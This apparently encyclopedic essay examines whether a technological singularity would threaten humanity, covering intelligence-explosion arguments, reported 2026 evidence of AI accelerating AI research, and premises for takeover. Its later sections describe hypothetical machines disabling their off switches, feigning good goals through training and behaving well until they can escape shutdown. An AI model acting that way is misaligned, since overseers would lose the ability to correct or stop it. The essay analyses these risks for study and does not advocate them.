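# Whether a technological singularity would threaten humanity in a way that other technologies do not

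## What the singularity and the end of humanity mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines better than people at research advance technology beyond what humans can predict or control. Some writers think it could end humanity. Others reply that people could have said the same of any powerful tool since fire, that technology has on balance done a lot of good, and that intelligent machines are the next powerful tool.

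"Singularity" and "the end of humanity" each have several meanings, so a person can believe the danger is real under one pair of meanings and reject it under another.

### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the word to human history. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The remark is a single sentence about progress in general and does not mention thinking machines.

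In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He began the abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

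Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to von Neumann's word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence by one of four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He based his case for a sharp break on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, but humans can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such tests much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans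 have left other animals. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge called a mind like a human one but much faster "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speed alone would produce the largest change. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand subjective years might never reach a single human insight. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ from a human one in kind, roughly as a human mind differs from a dog's.

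The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity from a different argument. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that technology advances exponentially because each stage of development supplies the means for the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its first years. He compares people who fail to see this coming to a lake owner who ignores lily pads while they cover less than 1 percent of the water, although after seven more doublings they will cover the whole lake. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. To anyone who had not, growth would be so steep that it would look like a rupture in history, though it would always remain finite.

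### Three senses of "singularity"

These writers were describing different things. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped make the case that superintelligence is dangerous, sorted their ideas into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that change accelerates because it produces further change. Vinge's school holds that minds smarter than humans will make a future too strange for humans to foresee. The third school, which descends from Good, holds that smarter minds will make still smarter minds.

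The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but, as Yudkowsky points out, conflict in their strong forms. If progress follows curves so smooth that one can predict which inventions will arrive in 2099, then there is no horizon. And if machines take over the work of invention, progress should leave the old curve, because it would run at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons.

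The argument that a singularity threatens humanity depends much more on the intelligence explosion than on acceleration or the horizon. Acceleration alone threatens nobody's survival, since medicines and computers could improve at a rising rate while people went on deciding what to build. The horizon also gives the argument little support, because someone who cannot foresee anything beyond a certain date cannot foresee extinction there either. The argument requires a more limited kind of ignorance, which Yudkowsky's own example of the horizon illustrates. A spectator would have to play as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to know where it would move next, but could still predict who would win without knowing the move.

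The argument depends on machines that can outplan people and that people can no longer correct. An intelligence explosion would produce such machines, but a slow climb to superintelligence might too. An explosion adds to the danger by leaving less time to notice and repair a fault. Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

The distinction matters when public figures announce that the singularity is here. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so in July 2026 while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is the accelerating sense of the word. He could be right about the curve even if people remain firmly in control.

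### Four ways in which humanity could end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worst outcomes their standard term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. Because the loss must be permanent, the definition excludes horrors from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade.

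Four outcomes can lie behind the phrase "the end of humanity", and they leave very different worlds.

| Outcome | Who remains | What is gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody, and no successors | Everything people would have gone on to do |
| Collapse without recovery | Survivors, perhaps many | Most of their technology and economy, and the ability to rebuild them |
| Permanent disempowerment | People, perhaps in comfort | Their control over their own future |
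| Replacement | Machines, with no humans beside them | The human species, though not intelligent life |

For a long time, extinction was almost unthinkable in the West. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons. Until the early nineteenth century, most people accepted the "Great Chain of Being", the belief that God's perfection ensured no kind of creature could die out. Christian teaching also ruled out the possibility that humanity could simply vanish.

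Philosophers who now take the possibility of human extinction seriously disagree about what would make it bad. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Going extinct in a catastrophe would mean suffering and early death for about 8 billion people, and nearly everyone agrees that this would be terrible. Some think these harms are all that would make extinction bad, since nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence. The philosopher Derek Parfit disagreed. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future.

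A collapse belongs with the other three outcomes only if it is permanent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggests that civilisation would probably rebuild itself in time even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent the rebuilding. A singularity is a less natural cause of collapse than of the other three outcomes, because it would leave the world with more technological capability than before, though under different control. A war fought with advanced machines, or over them, is more likely to cause a collapse.

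Disempowerment, in which humans live on but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them, is harder to judge. Vinge thought that physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. A kept animal can be miserable or well fed, but either way it does not control its own life. Some people would accept the comfortable version. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, describes "AI 2040", a scenario meant to show a good future in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AI systems. Torres objects that this future is made for people rather than with them, and that hardly anyone outside a small community wants it. On Bostrom's definition, losing control is an existential catastrophe only if it also deprives humanity of most of its potential. For those who count self-government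 as part of that potential, losing control automatically does this.

### Whether machine successors would count as an end

Even people who agree that humanity must not go extinct disagree about its replacement by machines. In an article for Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If machines took over and the last humans died, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

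Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on Earth, whatever its biology. He sees no reason to suppose that the boundary of a biological species matches what people have reason to value. He thinks it might be very good if human descendants altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people of today, and that permanently preventing such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. So some people could aim for a future in which *Homo sapiens* stays safe and unchanged, while others could consider that future a disaster.

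Others go further and welcome successors. The AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky described intelligent machines as "mind children", which suggests that people could leave the world to machines as gladly as parents leave it to their children. Torres cites the philosopher Derek Shiller's article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres reports that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people, but the one-sentence post leaves open what should happen to people. Kurzweil would reject the word "replacement" because he holds that humans and their technology merge and that the result is still human.

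Torres calls the wish for replacement "pro-extinctionist" and warns that two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. One wants to preserve the species, while the other wants to preserve intelligence and may be indifferent to the species or keen to see it replaced. They cannot settle this disagreement by definition alone because, as Finneron-Burns (2024) argues in *'Humanity'*, what a person takes humanity to be depends on what they value about humans.

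People who accept successors to humanity need not accept every kind. Bostrom holds that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for a good future, and some philosophers count descendants as human only if their moral status is comparable to ours. Machines that felt nothing and cared about nothing of worth would meet neither standard, so their takeover would be an existential catastrophe even under the broad definition of humanity.

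How humanity is replaced also matters. If machines killed 8 billion people, that would be a catastrophe whatever the machines later achieved. If people chose over many generations to become machines, or to have no more children, nobody would have to die early, and the disagreement would be entirely about what "humanity" means and how valuable it is. Writers who warn of a singularity mostly have the violent or unchosen case in mind, so their argument does not require a settled answer about the peaceful one.

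### Average benefit and the worst case

The reply that a singularity is one more tool depends on what "technology" and "tool" mean. Technology is the practical use of knowledge, and the devices and methods that result. A tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, as a carpenter uses a hammer. Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and sets off inventions in other fields, as steam power and electricity did. AI could well be a general-purpose technology. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence would be a tool. Vinge held that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

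People who call technology good usually mean that it has been good on average or in total. That can be true even if one technology kills everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world of 8 billion people develops 100 technologies, one after another. Each of the first 99 saves 100 million lives, for a total of 9.9 billion, and the hundredth kills all 8 billion people then alive. The balance is 1.9 billion lives saved, or an average of 19 million per technology.

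The average is favourable because gains in one place offset losses in another. Extinction also ends the series, so no later invention can make up for it. A favourable average does not establish whether any real technology resembles the hundredth.

Bostrom accepts humanity's survival so far as good evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. People have lived with these for hundreds of thousands of years, so none is likely to destroy humanity in the next hundred. The same reasoning doesn't apply to dangers that people are only now creating, because there is no record of surviving them. Bostrom compares this to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether the cave is empty.

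## Whether machines that improve machines would cause runaway progress

Good set out his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke it into separate premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the reasoning fails.

### Chalmers's argument and Prinz's reply

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

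1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will soon follow.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for each "soon". He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or lack of interest. He thought the most likely defeater was a decision, by people or by machines, not to continue. The argument did not depend on human-level AI arriving early, and in 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

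He gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and engineers could in principle copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on how developers build the first AI. They can usually keep improving a learning program, so one that reached the human level would soon pass it. A more accurate copy of a brain would not be more intelligent, so copying brains does not offer the same route to AI+.

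The step to AI++ is Good's feedback loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

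Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in the results. He compares Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. One comparison between two people is weak evidence for a rule about machines, and Chalmers does not claim to have a decisive argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he responded to 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

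He reported a parody of the argument that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. A "superteacher" would surpass all existing teachers at every kind of teaching, including the teaching of teachers, and so would train better teachers still, leading to a "teaching explosion." Nobody expects one, so if Good's reasoning supported it equally well, that reasoning would do what philosophers call proving too much, which means establishing something plainly false as well. But teachers always have to work with the same human brain, whose limits probably bring diminishing returns, whereas designers of machines can change the thing that does the learning.

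The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), one of the commentators, objected that Chalmers's argument proves both too much and too little. It proves too much because of Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that advanced civilisations would run so many simulated worlds that most minds would be simulated. If superintelligence is as likely as Chalmers thinks, Prinz reasoned, it probably exists already and people are living in one of its simulations. The argument proves too little because its conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, and the creators of a simulation would probably destroy its inhabitants before they could build a rival. Prinz added that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might stop people first.

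Chalmers replied that superintelligent creators would probably leave most simulations to run unwatched, as scientists do now, and would have little to fear from them. He was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity unless defeaters prevent one. The objection that his argument proves too much should persuade only people who accept the simulation argument. Critics who say it proves too little have some merit on their side, because nobody can turn his conclusion into a probability without estimating how likely the defeaters are.

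### A simple model of the feedback loop

A single equation makes it easier to see how much depends on the returns to research:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the ability of AI systems to do AI research, dA/dt is how fast that ability grows, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r is the return to research effort. If A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, which is about 1.4 times for r = 0.5, twice for r = 1 and about 2.8 times for r = 1.5. Better researchers get more done, which raises r, but they also use up the easy discoveries and leave harder ones, which lowers it.

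Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year.

| Years from the start | A if r = 0.5 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The three cases look much alike after a year, which is one reason why it is hard to tell from early data which one applies. They differ in how long each doubling takes. With r = 0.5, the first doubling of A takes about 20 months and the second about 28. With r = 1, every doubling takes just under 17 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly four years.

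Chalmers discusses a more extreme version, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months, so the infinite series of doublings again ends after four years. This corresponds to r = 2.

No real quantity would become infinite, because energy is finite, signals cannot travel faster than light, and factories need time to make chips. Progress would eventually level off, and the equation would no longer describe it. How able machines become before then matters more than whether the equation goes to infinity. If the limit were A = 16, the r = 1.5 curve would reach it after three years, with machines sixteen times as able as at the start. Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is close to the physical limit.

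Intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers points out that an argument for explosive growth on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. A claim of an explosion therefore has to be about something people care about for its own sake, such as how many years of human research a machine can do in a month.

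### Harder ideas, slow experiments and slow adoption

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown the returns to be high enough for runaway progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), he challenges the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His reasons include that good ideas become harder to find, that slow steps hold up the rest of research, and that physics limits computing. He then argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. In an earlier working paper (Thorstad 2022), he called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which leaves open that they are true but puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

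The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from computer chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

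The same figures can be used against Thorstad. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times over the period, so each doubling needed only around 15 percent more researchers than the last. Better chips might also increase the number of AI researchers, unlike human ones, because a company can run more copies on better hardware. If each doubling of ability also doubled the amount of research, effort would grow much faster than difficulty, and r would be above 1. This argument assumes that AI research resembles chip design, but Bloom and his colleagues found that ideas became harder to find much more quickly in some other fields. It also assumes that extra researchers are useful even if they must share the same computers for experiments.

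One objection to runaway progress is that bottlenecks would limit it. If machines could do nine-tenths of AI research instantly while the remaining tenth went on at its old pace, research as a whole would go only ten times faster, however clever the machines became. For example, a large training run can take weeks, and a machine that thinks faster still has to wait for the result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own progress could come to be limited by computing power, and by tasks that resist automation as they take up more of researchers' time.

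Better researchers can get around some bottlenecks by choosing more informative experiments, learning from smaller ones and finding methods that need less computing. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Bottlenecks are a strong argument against unlimited acceleration, but a much weaker one against a burst of progress large enough to make machines far more capable than people.

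Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that even if AI methods improve quickly, the effects will take decades, because organisations have to change before they can benefit. Their example is electrification. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but factories became much more productive only about forty years later. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor, laid out the factory to suit the flow of work and changed how they organised and trained their workers.

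This example applies poorly to an intelligence explosion because the feedback loop needs only a few AI companies to adopt the new machines, and they do so very quickly. In June 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were still doing less work in OpenAI's research organisation than its human staff. By early September, Help Net Security reports, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Hospitals and governments will not adopt them that quickly. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that living standards would leap within a year or two, but little reason to doubt that the machines' abilities would leap inside a laboratory.

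### What happened in 2026

The most detailed evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and in November METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

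Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

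Even if the figure is right, a doubling of pace does not establish that r is above 1, because in the model the speed of progress also doubles over four years when r is only 0.5. An explosion would differ in that each doubling of ability would take less time than the last, and one year of data is too short to show that. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to a loop. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

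Figures from Anthropic give some idea of how much bottlenecks matter. Staff who used its best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, so part of the gap may exist because staff overestimated their productivity. Anthropic had earlier reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was of equal quality, each researcher's total output had at least doubled, though others at METR disagreed. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed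 several times.

Google's leaders also say that AI is helping to build its successors. On 14 October co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", as the blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027*. Brin explained that Google's researchers and models were working together on the next versions of those models. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. These remarks are weaker evidence than a measurement, and they do not show how large the effect is.

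Outsiders can more easily judge what machines can discover without much help, and mathematics offered examples in 2025. In May, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. AI systems spend much of their computing on matrix multiplication, and AlphaEvolve also sped up one matrix multiplication step in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

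These results make it hard to argue that machines can only recombine what people already know. But they come from work in which people or programs can readily check an answer. Some AI research tasks are also easy to check, and agents do well on them. In an Anthropic study, automated researchers looked for training methods that would reduce particular kinds of bad behaviour in a model. According to The Indian Express, in *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*, they improved the model's scores on all ten benchmarks, and within six hours, on average, their best method beat what experienced human researchers had proposed. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

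AI agents have done much worse at research when nobody has defined success in advance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, describes an experiment in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to tackle the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had thought of directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They then kept weaker ideas and answered criticism by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for using the models unspent.

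Even where success is easy to measure, the improvements agents find are often shallow. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, agents on several benchmarks achieve "surface-level speedups" without discovering new algorithms. In a test called AlgoTune, for example, an agent made one program run 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python code with calls to an existing fast library. The article also compares contributions to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two improvements found by AI systems were worth about 1 percent each, while a leading human invention was worth 21 percent.

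Machines might not need to make inventions of that size to cause an explosion. Thousands of cheap agents could make 1 percent improvements that add up to a great deal, until the easy ones ran out. But if r would fall without large inventions, human researchers still limit the loop. OpenAI's own data fit this reading. By August, its agents had taken on more work at every stage of research, but they still rarely did high-level planning.

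Forecasters disagree about how long that will last, and some have changed their minds quickly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In November 2026, after METR's report, the group moved its dates earlier. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027 after all, Mother Jones reported. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz shares much of their alarm, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. A forecast that can move by years in eleven months is sensitive to small amounts of new evidence, as any forecast of a feedback loop must be when r is close to 1.

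### Whether the danger depends on an explosion

A low value of r would not remove the danger, since slow progress could also produce machines that outplan people and resist correction. In the model, ability still grows without limit when r = 0.5, but more slowly. If an ability of A = 4 were enough to outplan any human organisation, machines would reach it after two years with r = 1.5 and after four with r = 0.5. Progress that stopped above the human level could also leave machines permanently ahead of people.

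Machines could outpace people without being much cleverer in every respect. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. People could not keep up with such a being, even if each of its thoughts was one a human could have.

Chalmers notes that an explosion in one ability, such as programming, brings an explosion in another only if the two are correlated. Machines might become very good at designing machines but remain mediocre at strategy or persuasion. He suspects that enough abilities are correlated to matter, partly because a machine that excels at design could build a separate system with the missing skill, but he considers the extent of the correlation an open question.

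An explosion would leave people less time to fix problems. Suppose it takes a year to test a new generation of machines thoroughly and fix its faults, and that a new generation arrives each time A doubles. With r = 0.5 or r = 1, people always finish before the next generation arrives. With r = 1.5, they finish in time only once, because the first doubling takes 14 months. The second takes ten months, the third seven and the fourth five, so people would be using machines they had not finished testing to design the next ones. A fast loop could also turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, putting a single company or system far ahead before others could respond. Slower growth would give rivals and regulators years to catch up, though they would still have to act during that time.

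## How machines beyond human ability could end humanity

Suppose that machines do come to surpass people at research, planning and persuasion, whether in an explosion or after a slow climb. That alone would harm nobody. To reach an existential catastrophe, the argument needs four further premises:

1. The machines gain decisive power, meaning enough to prevail if they and people come into conflict.
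2. Their ends conflict with human survival or human control.
3. People do not correct or stop them in time.
4. The loss is permanent.

All four premises have to be true. Someone who gives each one an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a chance of about 41 percent.

### Decisive power

A machine far cleverer than people might gain decisive power, but so could large numbers of less clever machines. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of machines of roughly human intelligence running large parts of the economy and many weapons systems. A company can copy a trained program as often as its computers allow, whereas a person takes twenty years to raise and train.

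Machines could gain power quickly or slowly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts sets out the usual case for danger in order to look for its gaps. As she describes it, machines might take over rapidly, using technology and strategy that people could not match, or they might gain a little more money and influence than people each year until they had most of both.

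The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to all-knowing machines. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", thinks the argument doesn't require an all-knowing machine. He replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if later models keep improving, one will eventually be more intelligent than people.

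That reply shows that machines could be cleverer than people, but not that cleverness brings power. Pinker is right that a machine in a sealed room could not acquire a factory just by thinking. But companies want machines that can run experiments, spend money and give instructions, because such machines are more useful. A machine with such access can gain knowledge and resources much as a company does. So the first premise depends on both how able machines are and what people connect them to. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

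### Why no malice is needed

The argument for the second premise assumes only that a machine is good at reaching its goals, not that it is hostile. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro pointed out that some things are useful for almost any goal, an idea that philosophers call instrumental convergence. Money, energy and computing power help with most tasks. Continued operation helps too, because a machine cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off.

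Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine estimates a 90 percent chance of completing its task if people can switch it off and a 99 percent chance if they cannot. If its goal includes nothing except the task, it has a reason to disable the switch. This holds whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips, the example Bostrom made famous. A machine that tried to make as many paper clips as possible would have a use for all the metal on Earth and a reason to stop people from interfering.

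Conflict can arise even between goals that look compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied in a world of red cubes, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people would compete for it. Cappelen and colleagues add that companies will want AI workers that promote their employer's success. Companies already compete, often for gains that leave someone else worse off, so their machines would have goals that conflict with those of many people from the start.

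Grace's main objection is that useful machines need not pursue goals in this relentless way. The argument works best for a "utility maximiser", a system that always takes whatever action scores highest on a single measure of success. No physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so real systems only approximate it to some degree. The range runs from an ordinary thermostat to a hypothetical one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thinks many valuable systems could fall well short of that extreme, for instance by making sensible business plans for a supermarket chain without looking for strange new ways to raise its profits. If relentless machines are destructive, customers have a reason to prefer less relentless ones, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules.

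Some theorists expect machines to come to pursue their goals more relentlessly because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. A machine that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, so it would have a reason to make its preferences consistent. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards consistency, but nobody has measured how strong it is, and a machine might remove one inconsistency while leaving its preferences just as circular.

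Grace also doubts that a machine's goals would have to match human goals perfectly. People's values already differ, and the world survives. Machines that learn from many examples may come close enough. Some writers call human values fragile because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong, even though programs that learn from photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

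The usual reply is that a machine might learn to pursue something else while acting as though it had the right goals, because acting that way gets it through training. Grace concedes that if this happens, the machine's real goals could be almost anything. Cappelen and colleagues offer another reply. They argue that harmless machines would not end the problem, because a company that built a superintelligence that cared only about mathematics and ignored everyone would go back to work on one it could use.

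Grace's objections weaken the claim that almost any superintelligence would try to take control of everything, but they do much less to weaken the claim that some would. With many companies building many machines, a few will probably try. The danger then depends on whether the better-behaved machines, and the people who control them, are strong enough to contain those few.

### Correcting machines in time

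An off switch helps only if people realise they need to use it, can reach every copy of the machine, and can manage without the work it does. A machine that planned well and aimed to avoid shutdown would behave as people wanted until one of those conditions failed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the problem as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

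C_AI is the capacity of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap between them, G, widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have started with more capacity than they needed, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

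The usual objection is that people can control AI if they make the effort. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* column, makes this argument. It blames the "rogue" hacking episodes of 2026 on developers who switched off safeguards or left systems running unattended, and concludes that it is people who need watching.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to this line of thought, which it calls the Argument from Human Frailty. It accepts that curbing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks. But if every failure to control a machine counts as human frailty, the claim that less frailty would mean less risk is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do. People also learn from accidents caused by ordinary carelessness, but with a superintelligence they would probably have only one chance to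 get it right.

The column is probably right that a careful developer could control today's systems, but the third premise is about whether every developer of a dangerous system will be careful enough while competing with others who may not be. Developers would also have less time for testing if each generation of machines arrives sooner than the last.

### Permanence

People have regained control of their countries from dictators many times, because dictators grow old, their followers quarrel, and their subjects still know how to run things without them. A machine government might have none of these weaknesses. It could copy itself instead of dying, and after a few generations people might no longer know how to operate a power grid. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that the machines would not need to act quickly, since humanity would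 probably never regain control.

People might still recover their influence if the machines broke down, fought one another or came to depend on people for some kind of work. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count disempowerment as permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to recover that influence. Extinction is the only outcome for which the fourth premise needs no separate argument.

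### Misalignment, misuse and dependence

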